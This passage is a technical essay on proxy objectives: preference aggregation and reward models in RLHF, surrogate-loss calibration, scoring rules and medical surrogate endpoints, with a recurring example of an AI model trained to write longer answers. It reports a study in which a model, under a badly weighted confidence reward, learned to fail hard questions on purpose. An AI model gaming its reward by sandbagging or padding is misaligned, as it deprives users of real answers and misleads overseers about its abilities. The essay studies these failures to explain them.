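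Red wins only because the answers include green, which loses to it. If the colours are sampled in unequal proportions, red has the higher Borda count when green makes up more than a fifth of the answers, and blue does when green's share is smaller. In practice, green might be a weak answer that a language model produces in many wordings. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia and colleagues that gives near-duplicates less weight, though developers must first decide how to measure similarity. Many developers also replace each pair's votes with the majority choice before fitting. This changes the voting rule to one that counts majority wins, under which blue comes first.

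Borda counts can also differ from average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 point from reading about the grant, while the rest gain 10. Mentioning it benefits users by 1.2 points on average, but it loses 80% of comparisons. If the low-income students gained only 2 points, the average would be −0.4, but the comparisons would be the same. No method that uses only these comparisons can distinguish the two cases. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) gives a related example in which the option with the highest total utility loses the Borda count because it never ranks first on any question.

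The fit ranks answers by average utility if the disagreement is random noise with the same distribution for every answer. Even when it is not, a Borda count has some merit because it favours answers that most people find acceptable and limits the influence of a small group with extreme preferences. DPO does not avoid the problem. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, DPO replaces the explicit reward with an implicit one but has no theory of whose preferences count.

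Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a distribution of scores for each answer, so that disagreement among raters remains visible. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on all the data preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. One version of their method reduced this to 13% when it ranked answers by the low end of the predicted distribution. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

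Nash learning from human feedback drops the single score. It looks for a policy whose answers win at least half the time against those of any other policy. In the colour example, that policy always chooses blue. If majority preferences form a cycle, the policy mixes several answers. Halpern and colleagues report a worst-case comparison by Gölz and colleagues, in which utilities lie between 0 and 1 and η measures how reliably raters choose the answer they prefer. The best available average utility can be at least about η times that of the Borda winner. With one comparison per rater, no method can guarantee a factor below about η/2, and Nash learning achieves this bound.

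### Rewards inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from what a person does, so it needs a model of how rewards lead to actions. One model assumes the person always acts optimally. The Boltzmann model assumes noisy choices, with the probability of an action proportional to exp(k · Q), where Q is the action's long-run value and k measures the person's consistency. For a choice between two answers with no later consequences, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

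*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows which errors in such a model are harmless, given unlimited data. No error is harmless in the optimality model. The Boltzmann model still ranks all policies correctly if k is wrong, but not under any other error. It identifies the best policies under a wider range of errors, as long as the person takes the best actions most often. Either model may not identify even the best policies if it has the wrong discount rate, which sets how much less a later reward counts, or is wrong about what actions lead to.

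A small error in the assumed discount factor can produce a reward that reverses the behaviour it was inferred from. Suppose a person gains 5 points by entering a room that they must leave one step later, and each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.91. A learner that assumes 0.90 can explain the person's choice to enter with a reward of 905 for entering and −1,000 for leaving, since 905 − 900 = 5. At the true discount factor, that reward makes the visit worth 905 − 910 = −5, so a system that maximised it would avoid the room.

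*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves the general version. It measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies alike. If the learner is wrong about the discount rate or the effects of actions, even by an arbitrarily small amount, no bound below 0.5 can be guaranteed on the distance between the inferred reward and the true one. Rewards that far apart have little in common. These are worst-case results. A learner that favours simple rewards would be unlikely to choose 905 and −1,000, and restricting the set of allowed rewards may help if the set still contains the true one.

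Preference training on single answers involves no discounting, so it avoids that error. A wrong k is more harmful there than the ranking result suggests, because it multiplies every reward by a constant, which has the same effect on the policy as changing β. If k varies between comparisons, no single constant can correct for it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes adjusting k to give less weight to comparisons that a cognitive bias has probably distorted.

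Learning the person's decision process along with their reward would avoid having to assume how they decide, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that behaviour alone generally cannot determine both. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) instead trains a model to predict rewards from behaviour, which requires examples with known rewards. More data without known rewards does not solve the problem. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), simulated raters followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but the learner saw slightly wrong features of the options they compared. The paper's theoretical error bound shrinks with more comparisons, but only down to a floor determined largely by the wrong features.

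### Standard errors and decisions

When raters each label many pairs, comparisons by the same rater are not independent, so both the textbook and the basic sandwich standard errors for a Bradley-Terry fit can be wrong. If 50 raters each judge one pair of answers 20 times and never change their minds, the 1,000 comparisons contain only as much information as 50. The textbook standard error is too small by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. A sandwich formula that groups comparisons by rater would correct this.

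Other complications are harder to handle. For example, new answers arrive constantly, and developers choose the next comparisons based on earlier ones. Liu and colleagues say that finding inference methods that remain valid under these conditions is a largely open problem.

Even a correct standard error would measure only the uncertainty about the pseudo-true reward, not the quality of the policy that maximises it. In the DPO example, when raters compare only responses 1 and 3, the fit to those comparisons is perfect, but the trained policy is worse than the one before training. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* gives a two-answer example where a reward looks predictive during training, but maximising it lowers the share of acceptable answers. White's theorem does not limit the gap in true value between the answer with the highest fitted reward and the best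 available answer.

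## When minimising a surrogate loss also minimises the true one

For some proxies, it has been proved that lowering the proxy far enough also lowers the target. The best-known examples are the loss functions for training classifiers. Developers want a spam filter to make few mistakes, but they almost always train it by minimising a surrogate loss, which is easier to work with than the number of mistakes. They rely on theorems that connect the surrogate loss to the error rate. Reward training can violate the premises of these theorems even when the reward model fits its data well.

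### Why classifiers do not count mistakes

Suppose each case x has a true label y, either +1 or −1, and a classifier gives x a score f(x), predicting +1 if the score is positive and −1 otherwise. The prediction is right whenever the margin, m = y · f(x), is positive. A small change in the classifier's parameters usually leaves the number of mistakes unchanged, so we usually can't tell from that number which way to adjust them. Even for linear rules, finding the one with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard in general, and no known algorithm for it stays fast as the data grow.

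The logistic loss, log₂(1 + e^(−m)), and the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), fall gradually as the margin rises. Both are convex, so if the score is linear in its parameters, a downhill search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not the global minimum.

Both losses are also at least 1 whenever the classifier makes a mistake, so the average loss is an upper limit on the error rate. This limit is loose when the labels are noisy. If 70% of the emails that look a certain way are spam, the average logistic loss on them cannot go below 0.88, while the best filter misclassifies only 30% of them.

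### Classification calibration

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, got a stronger result by measuring how far each loss is above its lowest achievable value. A surrogate is classification-calibrated if, whenever one label (+1 or −1) is more likely than the other for a given case, requiring the score to be zero or have the less likely label's sign strictly raises the lowest achievable expected surrogate loss. A convex surrogate is classification-calibrated if and only if it is differentiable at zero and its derivative there is negative.

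A loss can be convex and always decreasing and still fail the test. Bartlett and colleagues give an example that equals e^(−2m) for negative margins and e^(−m) for positive ones, so it has a kink at zero. For every η between 1/3 and 2/3, the score that minimises the expected loss is zero, which does not show which label is more likely.

For any surrogate, their theorem states that

ψ(excess error) ≤ excess surrogate loss,

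where each excess is the distance from the lowest value that any function could reach. If the surrogate is calibrated, ψ is zero only at zero, so driving the excess loss to zero also drives the excess error to zero.

For the logistic loss, the expected loss of a score f is

η log₂(1 + e^(−f)) + (1 − η) log₂(1 + e^f).

The expected surrogate loss is lowest at f = ln[η/(1 − η)], where it equals the entropy h(η) = −η log₂ η − (1 − η) log₂(1 − η). If η is above 1/2, the right sign is positive, and the lowest loss without it is 1, at f = 0. The wrong sign therefore raises the surrogate loss by at least 1 − h(η) above its minimum. It also raises the chance of a mistake from 1 − η to η, an increase of θ = 2η − 1. In terms of θ, the lower bound on the increase in surrogate loss is ψ(θ) = 1 − h((1 + θ)/2). Because ψ is convex, the bound still holds when both increases are averaged over cases.

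| Surrogate loss | ψ(θ) | Excess error allowed by an excess loss of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge, max(0, 1 − m) | θ | 1 percentage point |
| Squared hinge, max(0, 1 − m)² | θ² | 10 points |
| Logistic, log₂(1 + e^(−m)) | 1 − h((1 + θ)/2) | 12 points |
| Exponential, e^(−m) | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 14 points |

For the last three losses, the allowed error shrinks only as the square root of the excess loss. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) proves that smooth losses generally have this rate under mild assumptions, though *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) constructs smooth losses with a linear rate. The hinge loss has the tightest bound in the table, but its best score is +1 or −1 whatever the value of η, so the score does not show how certain the prediction is.

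The table gives worst cases, which arise when many labels are close to coin tosses. If every label is at least 90% predictable, a bound in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) reduces the 12 points for the logistic loss to 1.5.

### Scoring rules that reward honest probabilities

Unlike the hinge loss, the logistic loss recovers the probability η as well as the likelier label. Losses with this property are called proper scoring rules. Another is the Brier score, (q − A)², where q is the stated probability of an event and A is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the true probability is p, the expected score is

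p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not involve q, so the forecaster minimises the expected score by stating q = p. If the chance of rain is 70%, the expected score is 0.21 for a forecast of 70% and 0.30 for a forecast of 100%.

The absolute error |q − A| is not proper. Its expected value is p + (1 − 2p)q, which falls as q rises whenever p is above 1/2. A forecaster scored this way therefore does best by forecasting a 100% chance of rain whenever the chance is above 50%.

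### When the family of classifiers is too small

Bartlett and colleagues assumed that the classifier could be any function at all. With a restricted family, a calibrated loss can pick almost the worst available rule, as Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, showed with a one-dimensional example. Here is a version with 100 cases:

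| Number of cases | x | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.1 | +1 |
| 45 | −0.1 | −1 |
| 5 | 1 | −1 |
| 5 | −1 | +1 |

Predicting +1 whenever x is positive gives 10 mistakes. Suppose we instead fit a linear score wx by minimising a calibrated convex loss (by symmetry, the intercept can be zero). From w = 0, raising w by one unit increases the margins of the 90 near points by 0.1 each, or 9 in total, and reduces those of the 10 far points by 1 each, or 10 in total. The loss therefore falls as w becomes negative, and because it is convex, its minimum is at a negative w. The fitted rule predicts +1 when x is negative and makes 90 mistakes.

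More data from the same population would not help, because the pseudo-true parameter has the wrong sign. A richer family of scores would help if it included, for instance, x − 2x³, which classifies all 100 cases correctly. The reward linear in answer length reversed a unanimous preference in much the same way.

Some guarantees still hold in small families if they contain a good rule with comfortable margins. If some linear rule with coefficients of size at most B reaches a margin of at least 1 on all but a share ν of cases, then minimising the hinge loss over such rules gives an error rate below (B + 1)ν. In the example, B is 10 and ν is 0.1, so the bound is 110%, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%. If only 1% of cases were far out, the bound would be 11%. Ben-David and colleagues prove that no convex loss can improve on this worst case by more than a factor of about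 two.

Even on well-behaved data, minimising the logistic loss can produce a linear rule that makes many more errors than the best one. In *Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss*, Ji, Ahn and colleagues (2022) constructed a distribution on which the minimiser's error rate is of the order of the square root of the best linear rule's error rate. If the best rule errs on 1% of cases, the fitted one could err on something like 10%. An extra step using the hinge loss brings the error rate back to roughly the order of the best rule's.

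Zhong, with Pranjal Awasthi, Anqi Mao and Mehryar Mohri, developed bounds for specific families, such as linear rules with bounded coefficients and small neural networks. The bounds measure each excess from the best member of the family, but they need an extra term, the minimizability gap. This is the lowest average loss that any one member can reach, minus the average that would result from choosing the best member separately for each case. In the 100-case example, a line can fit any one case almost perfectly, but no line has an average logistic loss much below 1 across all of them. The gap is therefore about 0.999, and the bound permits almost any error rate. The gap disappears when the family includes every function. Otherwise it depends on the unknown distribution, so an analyst generally cannot calculate it.

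Changing the target can also remove the guarantee. Developers who worry about tampering may count a prediction as a mistake if a small change to the input could flip it. Zhong shows that, for this target, common convex losses have no useful bound for most model families used in practice.

### When the cases in use differ from the training data

The theorem also evaluates both losses on the same distribution, though a limited change is tolerable. If no kind of case becomes more than three times as common, the average excess loss at most triples, because the expected excess loss on each kind is never negative. This assumes that the labels of a given kind of case keep the same probabilities. If spammers start to write like colleagues, that assumption fails, and low loss on last year's mail no longer guarantees low loss on new mail.

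Bradley-Terry fitting is logistic regression on comparisons, so a rich enough reward model with plenty of data will predict which answer most raters prefer, provided that their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the pairs resemble those in its training data. But developers want a good policy, and Liu and colleagues describe the learned reward as a surrogate objective for that policy. No calibration theorem covers this second surrogate. According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), several experiments found that reward models that ranked more pairs correctly did not necessarily produce better language models.

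The gap between reward error and regret has a simple formula. For a single prompt, let ε be the root-mean-square error of the learned reward r̂ on answers from the reference policy. For any other policy π, let C(π) be the average of π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) over its own answers. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, r̂ misjudges the average reward of π by at most ε√C(π). If π̂ maximises r̂ and π* is the best policy, then

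regret of π̂ ≤ ε[√C(π*) + √C(π̂)].

Suppose the learned reward is exact except on one strange answer, which the reference policy writes once in 10,000 times. That answer is worth 0, but the learned reward gives it 10, and the best answer is worth 5. The error ε is only 0.1, yet the policy that maximises the learned reward always writes the strange answer, so its regret is 5. Here C(π̂) is 10,000, so the bound allows for the full 10-point overestimate. If the reference policy wrote the strange answer 100 times less often, ε would fall to 0.01 and the regret would still be 5.

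Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that optimising a learned reward can produce a poor policy even when the reward model is correctly specified. They assume that the true reward is linear in known features and that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model. The estimated reward then converges to the truth, but only by a measure that gives little weight to differences the comparisons rarely tested. They construct cases in which the policy that always picks the highest-scoring answer has an expected regret of at least 0.1, however many comparisons there are. If the policy instead marks down poorly tested answers, its regret shrinks as comparisons accumulate, provided that the data cover the good answers adequately.

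Coverage limits what alignment methods can achieve and is not just a feature of these proofs. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) gives a lower bound on the regret of any alignment method that has only a reward model with a given average error. The bound depends on how well the reference policy covers the better policy developers hope to reach.

### Paying a language model for calibrated confidence

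A proper scoring rule can repair a specific fault in AI training. Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually pays 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence q with each answer and paid it

A − (q − A)²,

where A is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

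The first term is essential. The proof for the Brier score takes the probability p as fixed, which is reasonable for rain, but a language model chooses the answer that it then rates. Under the Brier term alone, an honest model expects −p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1 and equally high at p = 0. When unsure, it could earn more by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting zero confidence. With the correctness term, the expected reward is

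p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

Reporting confidence honestly is still optimal, and the reward for doing so rises with p, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be right.

Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and the share correct in each group. Calibration error was 0.37 with the usual reward and 0.03 with the new one, and accuracy was 63.0% and 62.1% respectively. On mathematics, calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy stayed at about 73%.

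The relative weight of the two terms matters. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the Brier term by a weight k, so the expected reward for reporting confidence honestly is p − kp(1 − p). For k up to 1, this reward never falls as p rises. At k = 2, it is negative whenever p is between 0 and 1/2, so on hard questions the model gets more reward by failing on purpose, which gives 0.

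A three-billion-parameter model learned to do so, sometimes answering "Unknown" with zero confidence. On a version of HotpotQA with some passages removed, its accuracy on the hardest questions was 21.0% with the usual reward, 20.3% at k = 1 and 9.6% at k = 2. On the easiest questions, the figures were 62.7%, 63.2% and 53.0%. Training on the Brier score alone drove accuracy close to zero on every dataset. A faulty incentive did not always have much effect. At k = 2, accuracy collapsed on one mathematics dataset but barely changed on another. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the safe weight of k = 1 and also uses the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning.

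The proof guarantees calibration only on questions like those in training. On six other datasets, the model that Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA had a calibration error of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model trained with the usual reward. The HotpotQA model's error was still seven times what it had been on HotpotQA itself, and it still gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

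## When a surrogate endpoint is valid, and how it can mislead

A surrogate loss has a known formula, so mathematicians can prove how it relates to the error rate. Medical researchers who measure cholesterol instead of heart attacks have no such formula, so they have to estimate the relationship between the two from data, and a new drug can change that relationship.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

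After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Doctors wanted to suppress these beats because patients with ventricular arrhythmia had almost four times the risk of death from cardiac complications (Fleming and DeMets, 1996, *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*). Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed them. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the drugs for patients with life-threatening or severely symptomatic arrhythmias, although no trial had shown that they saved lives. More than 200,000 people a year eventually took them in the United States.

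The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether drugs that suppress extra heartbeats also reduce deaths. Its investigators enrolled patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, then randomly assigned them to an active drug or a placebo. By the surrogate measure, suppression of extra beats, the treatment worked for everyone in the comparison.

NEJM Journal Watch reports that after an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, caused 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial early and could not explain how the drugs killed patients. Later results showed that moricizine also raised the risk of death.

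The wordy assistant fits the same pattern. The treatment is reward training, the surrogate is the rater's score, and the outcome is the answer's worth to the user. For an answer of ℓ hundred words, the score is 5ℓ − ℓ² and the worth is 4ℓ − ℓ². Among answers of 50 to 150 words, a higher score always goes with a higher worth. A developer who had seen only such answers would have a good argument for training on the score, much like the doctors' argument for suppressing extra beats.

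### Prentice's criteria

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter standard than correlation. He defined a surrogate as a variable for which a test of whether the treatment has no effect is also a valid test of whether it has no effect on the true outcome. Write Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate, T for the true outcome and f for a probability distribution. In the notation of Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, the definition is

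f(S | Z) = f(S) if and only if f(T | Z) = f(T).

They list four criteria for checking it:

1. f(T | Z) ≠ f(T): the treatment affects the true outcome.
2. f(S | Z) ≠ f(S): the treatment affects the surrogate.
3. f(T | S) ≠ f(T): the surrogate predicts the true outcome.
4. f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S): among patients with the same surrogate value, the treatment makes no difference to the outcome.

The last condition, which one can call full capture, does most of the work. The outcome in each treatment group is an average over surrogate values,

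f(T | Z) = Σ f(T | S, Z) · f(S | Z).

Under full capture, Z drops out of the first factor, so the treatment can change the outcome only by changing the surrogate. Suppose patients with arrhythmia have a 12% risk of death, those without it have a 3% risk, and a drug cuts the share with arrhythmia from 40% to 10%. Under full capture, the death rate falls by 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 percentage points, from 6.6% to 3.9%.

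Full capture is also the hardest condition to verify, because doing so means proving that an effect is absent. Buyse and Molenberghs use data from a trial of interferon-alpha for macular degeneration, an eye disease. The surrogate is the loss of at least two lines of vision on an eye chart by six months, and the outcome is the loss of at least three lines by one year. Among patients without the early loss, 9 of 65 on placebo (14%) and 9 of 40 on interferon (23%) had the later one. The difference is not statistically significant, so the surrogate passes. But the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.65 to 5, so the treatment could still have a large effect that bypasses the surrogate. In *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher (2015) conclude that the criteria can discredit a poor surrogate but never truly validate a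 good one.

A surrogate that is valid for one comparison can be invalid for another. Prentice suggested that blood pressure might work for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not drugs that lower cholesterol. Smoking histories might work for comparing anti-smoking programmes, but not pills meant to prevent lung cancer in smokers. He was "somewhat pessimistic" about the concept because a surrogate must have exactly the same relationship to the outcome under every treatment being compared.

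The wordy assistant's score does not achieve full capture, which requires answers with equal scores to be worth the same whether they come from the model before or after training. A 200-word answer and a 300-word answer both score 6, but the first is worth 4 points to the user and the second 3. If training lengthened every answer from 200 to 300 words, the scores would not change, but each answer would be worth one point less to the user.

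### The proportion of treatment effect explained

Few surrogates capture everything, so Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin proposed in 1992 to measure how much a surrogate captures. (This is not the Freedman who criticised the sandwich formula.) Let β be the treatment's effect on the outcome, and β_S the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate. The proportion explained is

PE = 1 − β_S / β.

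The proportion of the treatment effect explained by a surrogate equals 1 if the surrogate captures the whole effect and 0 if adjusting for the surrogate leaves the estimated effect unchanged. One proposal is to accept a surrogate if the lower confidence limit for this proportion exceeds a threshold such as 0.5 or 0.75.

The proportion explained can exceed 100%, so it is not a true proportion. Suppose the arrhythmia drug is also slightly toxic and adds 1 percentage point to the risk of death, with or without arrhythmia. Deaths then fall from 6.6% to 4.9%, so β is −1.7 points, but the drug raises the risk among patients with the same rhythm, so β_S is +1. The proportion explained is 1 + 1/1.7, or 159%, because the surrogate does not capture the harm from toxicity.

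The ratio is also very imprecise unless β is large. MacCormick and colleagues say that β should be more than about four times its standard error, and Buyse and Molenberghs call such an effect rare. In the eye trial, β on the log-odds scale is only about 2.2 times its standard error, and the proportion explained is about 0.45. Even with β fixed at its estimate, the 95% interval for β_S gives proportions from −0.7 to 1.6. The ratio is even less precise when treatment strongly changes the surrogate, because the adjustment then becomes unstable.

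By a similar calculation, answer length "explained" 98% of the gain in reward that Singhal and colleagues measured. Experiments on language models can be large enough to estimate such a ratio precisely, but offsetting effects can still distort it. If training had also made answers of a given length score lower, the share explained by length would have exceeded 100%.

### Four causal reasons for failure

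Fleming and DeMets put the basic point in a sentence: "A correlate does not a surrogate make." They collected trials in which the surrogate and the outcome disagreed, including these:

| Treatment | Result on the surrogate | Result on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Zidovudine given early for HIV (Concorde trial) | CD4 count higher by 30 to 35 cells/mm³ | 95 deaths, against 76 with delayed treatment |
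| Milrinone for heart failure | Better cardiac output and exercise tolerance | 29% died, against 23% on placebo |
| Quinidine for atrial fibrillation | 50% in normal rhythm at one year, against 25% | 2.9% died, against 0.8% |
| Sodium fluoride for osteoporosis | Spinal bone density up 35% | 72 fractures outside the spine, against 24 on placebo |
| Interferon-gamma for an inherited immune disorder | No detectable change in the killing of bacteria | 70% fewer serious infections |

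They describe four causal patterns that could produce such results, but say that they can only speculate about which one applies to which trial.

In the simplest case, the surrogate is a by-product of the disease. CD4 cells, for example, are immune cells whose numbers fall as HIV infection advances. If the count only tracks the illness, a drug could raise it without helping the patient, which would fit the Concorde result. Answer length could likewise be a by-product of careful writing, which also makes answers better. Padding a careless answer would then not improve it.

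The Concorde result also fits a second pattern, in which losing CD4 cells does harm but the virus causes further harm in ways the drug does not affect. The drug then helps patients less than one would expect from their CD4 counts. Similarly, users may need an AI assistant's answers to be both detailed and accurate. Training the assistant on a score based on length might add useful detail without improving accuracy, so users would benefit less than one would expect from the score.

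Sometimes a treatment works in a way that the surrogate doesn't measure. Researchers testing interferon-gamma in children originally planned a placebo period too short to measure anything but the surrogates. If they hadn't changed the design before the trial began, they would probably have rejected a treatment that prevented most serious infections. A rater who looked only at the length of a model's answers would make the same mistake with a model that had learned to get its dates right, because correcting a date doesn't change the length.

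Fleming and DeMets think the fourth pattern, in which the treatment has effects of its own that are unrelated to the disease, is usually the most plausible. The researchers who tested fluoride concluded that it made bones denser but more brittle. Across 50 trials of cholesterol-lowering treatments, cholesterol fell by 10% on average and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and overall mortality rose by 1%. In a later trial, the drug simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%. The surrogate was the same, and the treatments' other effects may explain the difference in deaths. The overconfidence that came with Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty was a side effect of this kind.

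The two authors recommend using surrogates in early screening, to help decide which treatments deserve a large trial, and true outcomes in the large trial itself.

### The surrogate paradox

In a surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate, and better surrogate values are associated with better outcomes, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. The arrhythmia drug would be an example if its toxic effect added 5 percentage points to the risk of death instead of 1.

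| | Share with arrhythmia | Death risk with arrhythmia | Death risk without | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 40% | 12% | 3% | 6.6% |
| Drug | 10% | 17% | 8% | 8.9% |

Patients who have arrhythmia are more likely to die, with or without the drug. The drug removes three quarters of the arrhythmia, which lowers the death rate by 2.7 percentage points, but its toxicity raises the rate by 5 points. Any toxic effect above 2.7 points would increase deaths overall, and a trial that measured only arrhythmia could not detect the increase.

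Lengthening the wordy assistant's answers from 200 to 250 words produces a paradox, because the score rises from 6 to 6.25 while the value to the user falls from 4 points to 3.75.

*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) summarises three routes to the paradox that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele identified. One is direct harm, as with the toxic drug. For an assistant, this would be a side effect of training that the rater does not notice, such as false confidence.

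A surrogate can also mislead through confounding, where something else drives both the surrogate and the outcome. Suppose that damage to the heart muscle causes both the extra beats and the deaths. Patients with fewer extra beats then live longer, but suppressing the beats saves nobody, and a drug that is even slightly toxic will raise deaths. Randomising the drug does not remove this problem, because the trial does not randomise the extra beats. For the same reason, full capture in a set of trial data does not establish causation. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that adjusting for a surrogate is not the same as controlling it by experiment.

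Comparisons of AI answers can be confounded in the same way. If a strong model writes longer answers than a weak one, raters will see that longer answers tend to be better. Training the weak model to write more would not give it the strong model's knowledge.

The paradox can also arise when the treatment improves the surrogate in some people but the surrogate matters for others. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) reproduces an invented example by Chen and colleagues. Of every 1,000 patients, 700 are robust and survive almost equally well with or without arrhythmia. The other 300 are frail and always die if they have arrhythmia.

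| | Robust patients (700) | Frail patients (300) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal rhythm without the drug | 2% | 98% |
| Normal rhythm with the drug | 99% | 79% |
| Survival with arrhythmia | 98% | 0% |
| Survival with normal rhythm | 99% | 98% |
| Change in survivors due to the drug | +7 | −56 |

The drug raises the share of all patients with a normal heart rhythm by 62 percentage points. Survival would be 30 percentage points higher if everyone had a normal rhythm than if everyone had arrhythmia. Yet 49 more patients per 1,000 die with the drug than without it, because it restores a normal rhythm in patients who hardly need it and disturbs the rhythm of some who cannot live without it. The drug has no toxic effect and affects survival only through heart rhythm.

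An assistant would repeat this pattern if training made its replies longer for simple questions and shorter for hard ones. The average reply could become longer, and longer replies could be better on average, yet users with hard questions could lose more than the others gained.

Averages can also hide a milder version of the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment harms more people on the outcome than on the surrogate. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* defines this version and derives bounds that can sometimes confirm it or rule it out from observed data.

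Even the slightly toxic drug could meet that definition from *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017). Although it lowers deaths overall, it may kill some patients without causing an arrhythmia in anyone.

### Principal stratification

Comparing treated and untreated patients who have the same surrogate value can mislead. In the first arrhythmia example, the patients who still have arrhythmia on the drug are the quarter it didn't help, and they may be sicker than the untreated patients with arrhythmia.

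*Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) describes a different grouping, which Frangakis and Rubin proposed in 2002. It groups patients by two potential surrogate values, one with the drug and one without. With a yes-or-no surrogate such as arrhythmia, there are four groups: patients who have arrhythmia either way, patients who never have it, patients whose arrhythmia the drug suppresses, and patients in whom the drug causes it. The treatment a patient receives does not change their group, so comparing treated and untreated patients within a group measures a causal effect.

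Frangakis and Rubin call S a principal surrogate if the treatment has no effect on patients' outcomes when it does not change their surrogate. The toxic drug fails this test because it raises the risk of death in patients whose rhythm it does not affect.

Researchers see only one of the two values for each patient. If arrhythmia falls from 40% to 10%, the drug may have suppressed it in 30% of patients and caused it in none, or suppressed it in 40% and caused it in 10%. The trial data fit both possibilities. Even a principal surrogate can mislead. In Chen and colleagues' example, the drug acts only through the heart rhythm, so heart rhythm passes the test for a principal surrogate, but the paradox still occurs.

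Developers of language models have an advantage here because they can give the same prompts to the model before and after training and score both sets of answers. They can pick out the prompts on which the average score did not change and check whether the answers became less useful. In the example of the rater that prefers longer answers, this would identify the prompts on which answers had grown from 200 to 300 words. Someone would still have to measure usefulness without relying on the rater.

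### Conditions that exclude the paradox

Three conditions together rule out the paradox. Suppose higher values are better for both the surrogate and the outcome, and let m₁(s) and m₀(s) be the average outcomes of treated and untreated patients with surrogate value s.

- Among treated patients, a higher surrogate value never goes with a worse average outcome, so m₁(s) never falls as s rises.
- The treatment shifts the whole distribution of the surrogate upwards: for every value s, treated patients are at least as likely as untreated ones to exceed it.
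- At every surrogate value, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones: m₁(s) ≥ m₀(s).

The proof starts from the average outcome of treated patients, which is the average of m₁ over their surrogate values. The first two conditions imply that this average is at least the average of m₁ over the untreated patients' surrogate values. The last condition implies that the latter is at least the average of m₀ over the same values, which is the average outcome of untreated patients.

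The toxic drug violates the last condition. The condition on the whole distribution is easier to overlook, because a drug can improve the average without meeting it. Suppose the risk of death is 2% for patients with no extra beats, 4% for those with 10 an hour and 30% for those with 30 an hour, whether or not they take a drug. These groups contain 10%, 80% and 10% of patients without the drug, and 60%, 20% and 20% with it. The drug lowers the average from 11 extra beats an hour to 8, but deaths rise from 6.4% to 8.0%. This example satisfies all four of Prentice's criteria. With a yes-or-no surrogate, however, the paradox cannot occur within the trial that supplied the data if the surrogate captures the drug's full effect and predicts better outcomes.

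The wordy assistant fails the condition on equal surrogate values, since a 300-word answer after training can be worth less than a 200-word answer with the same score before training. In a related failure, which can occur with any reward model, training slightly improves most answers but ruins a few. This can raise the average score while lowering the average worth, if the score understates how bad the ruined answers are.

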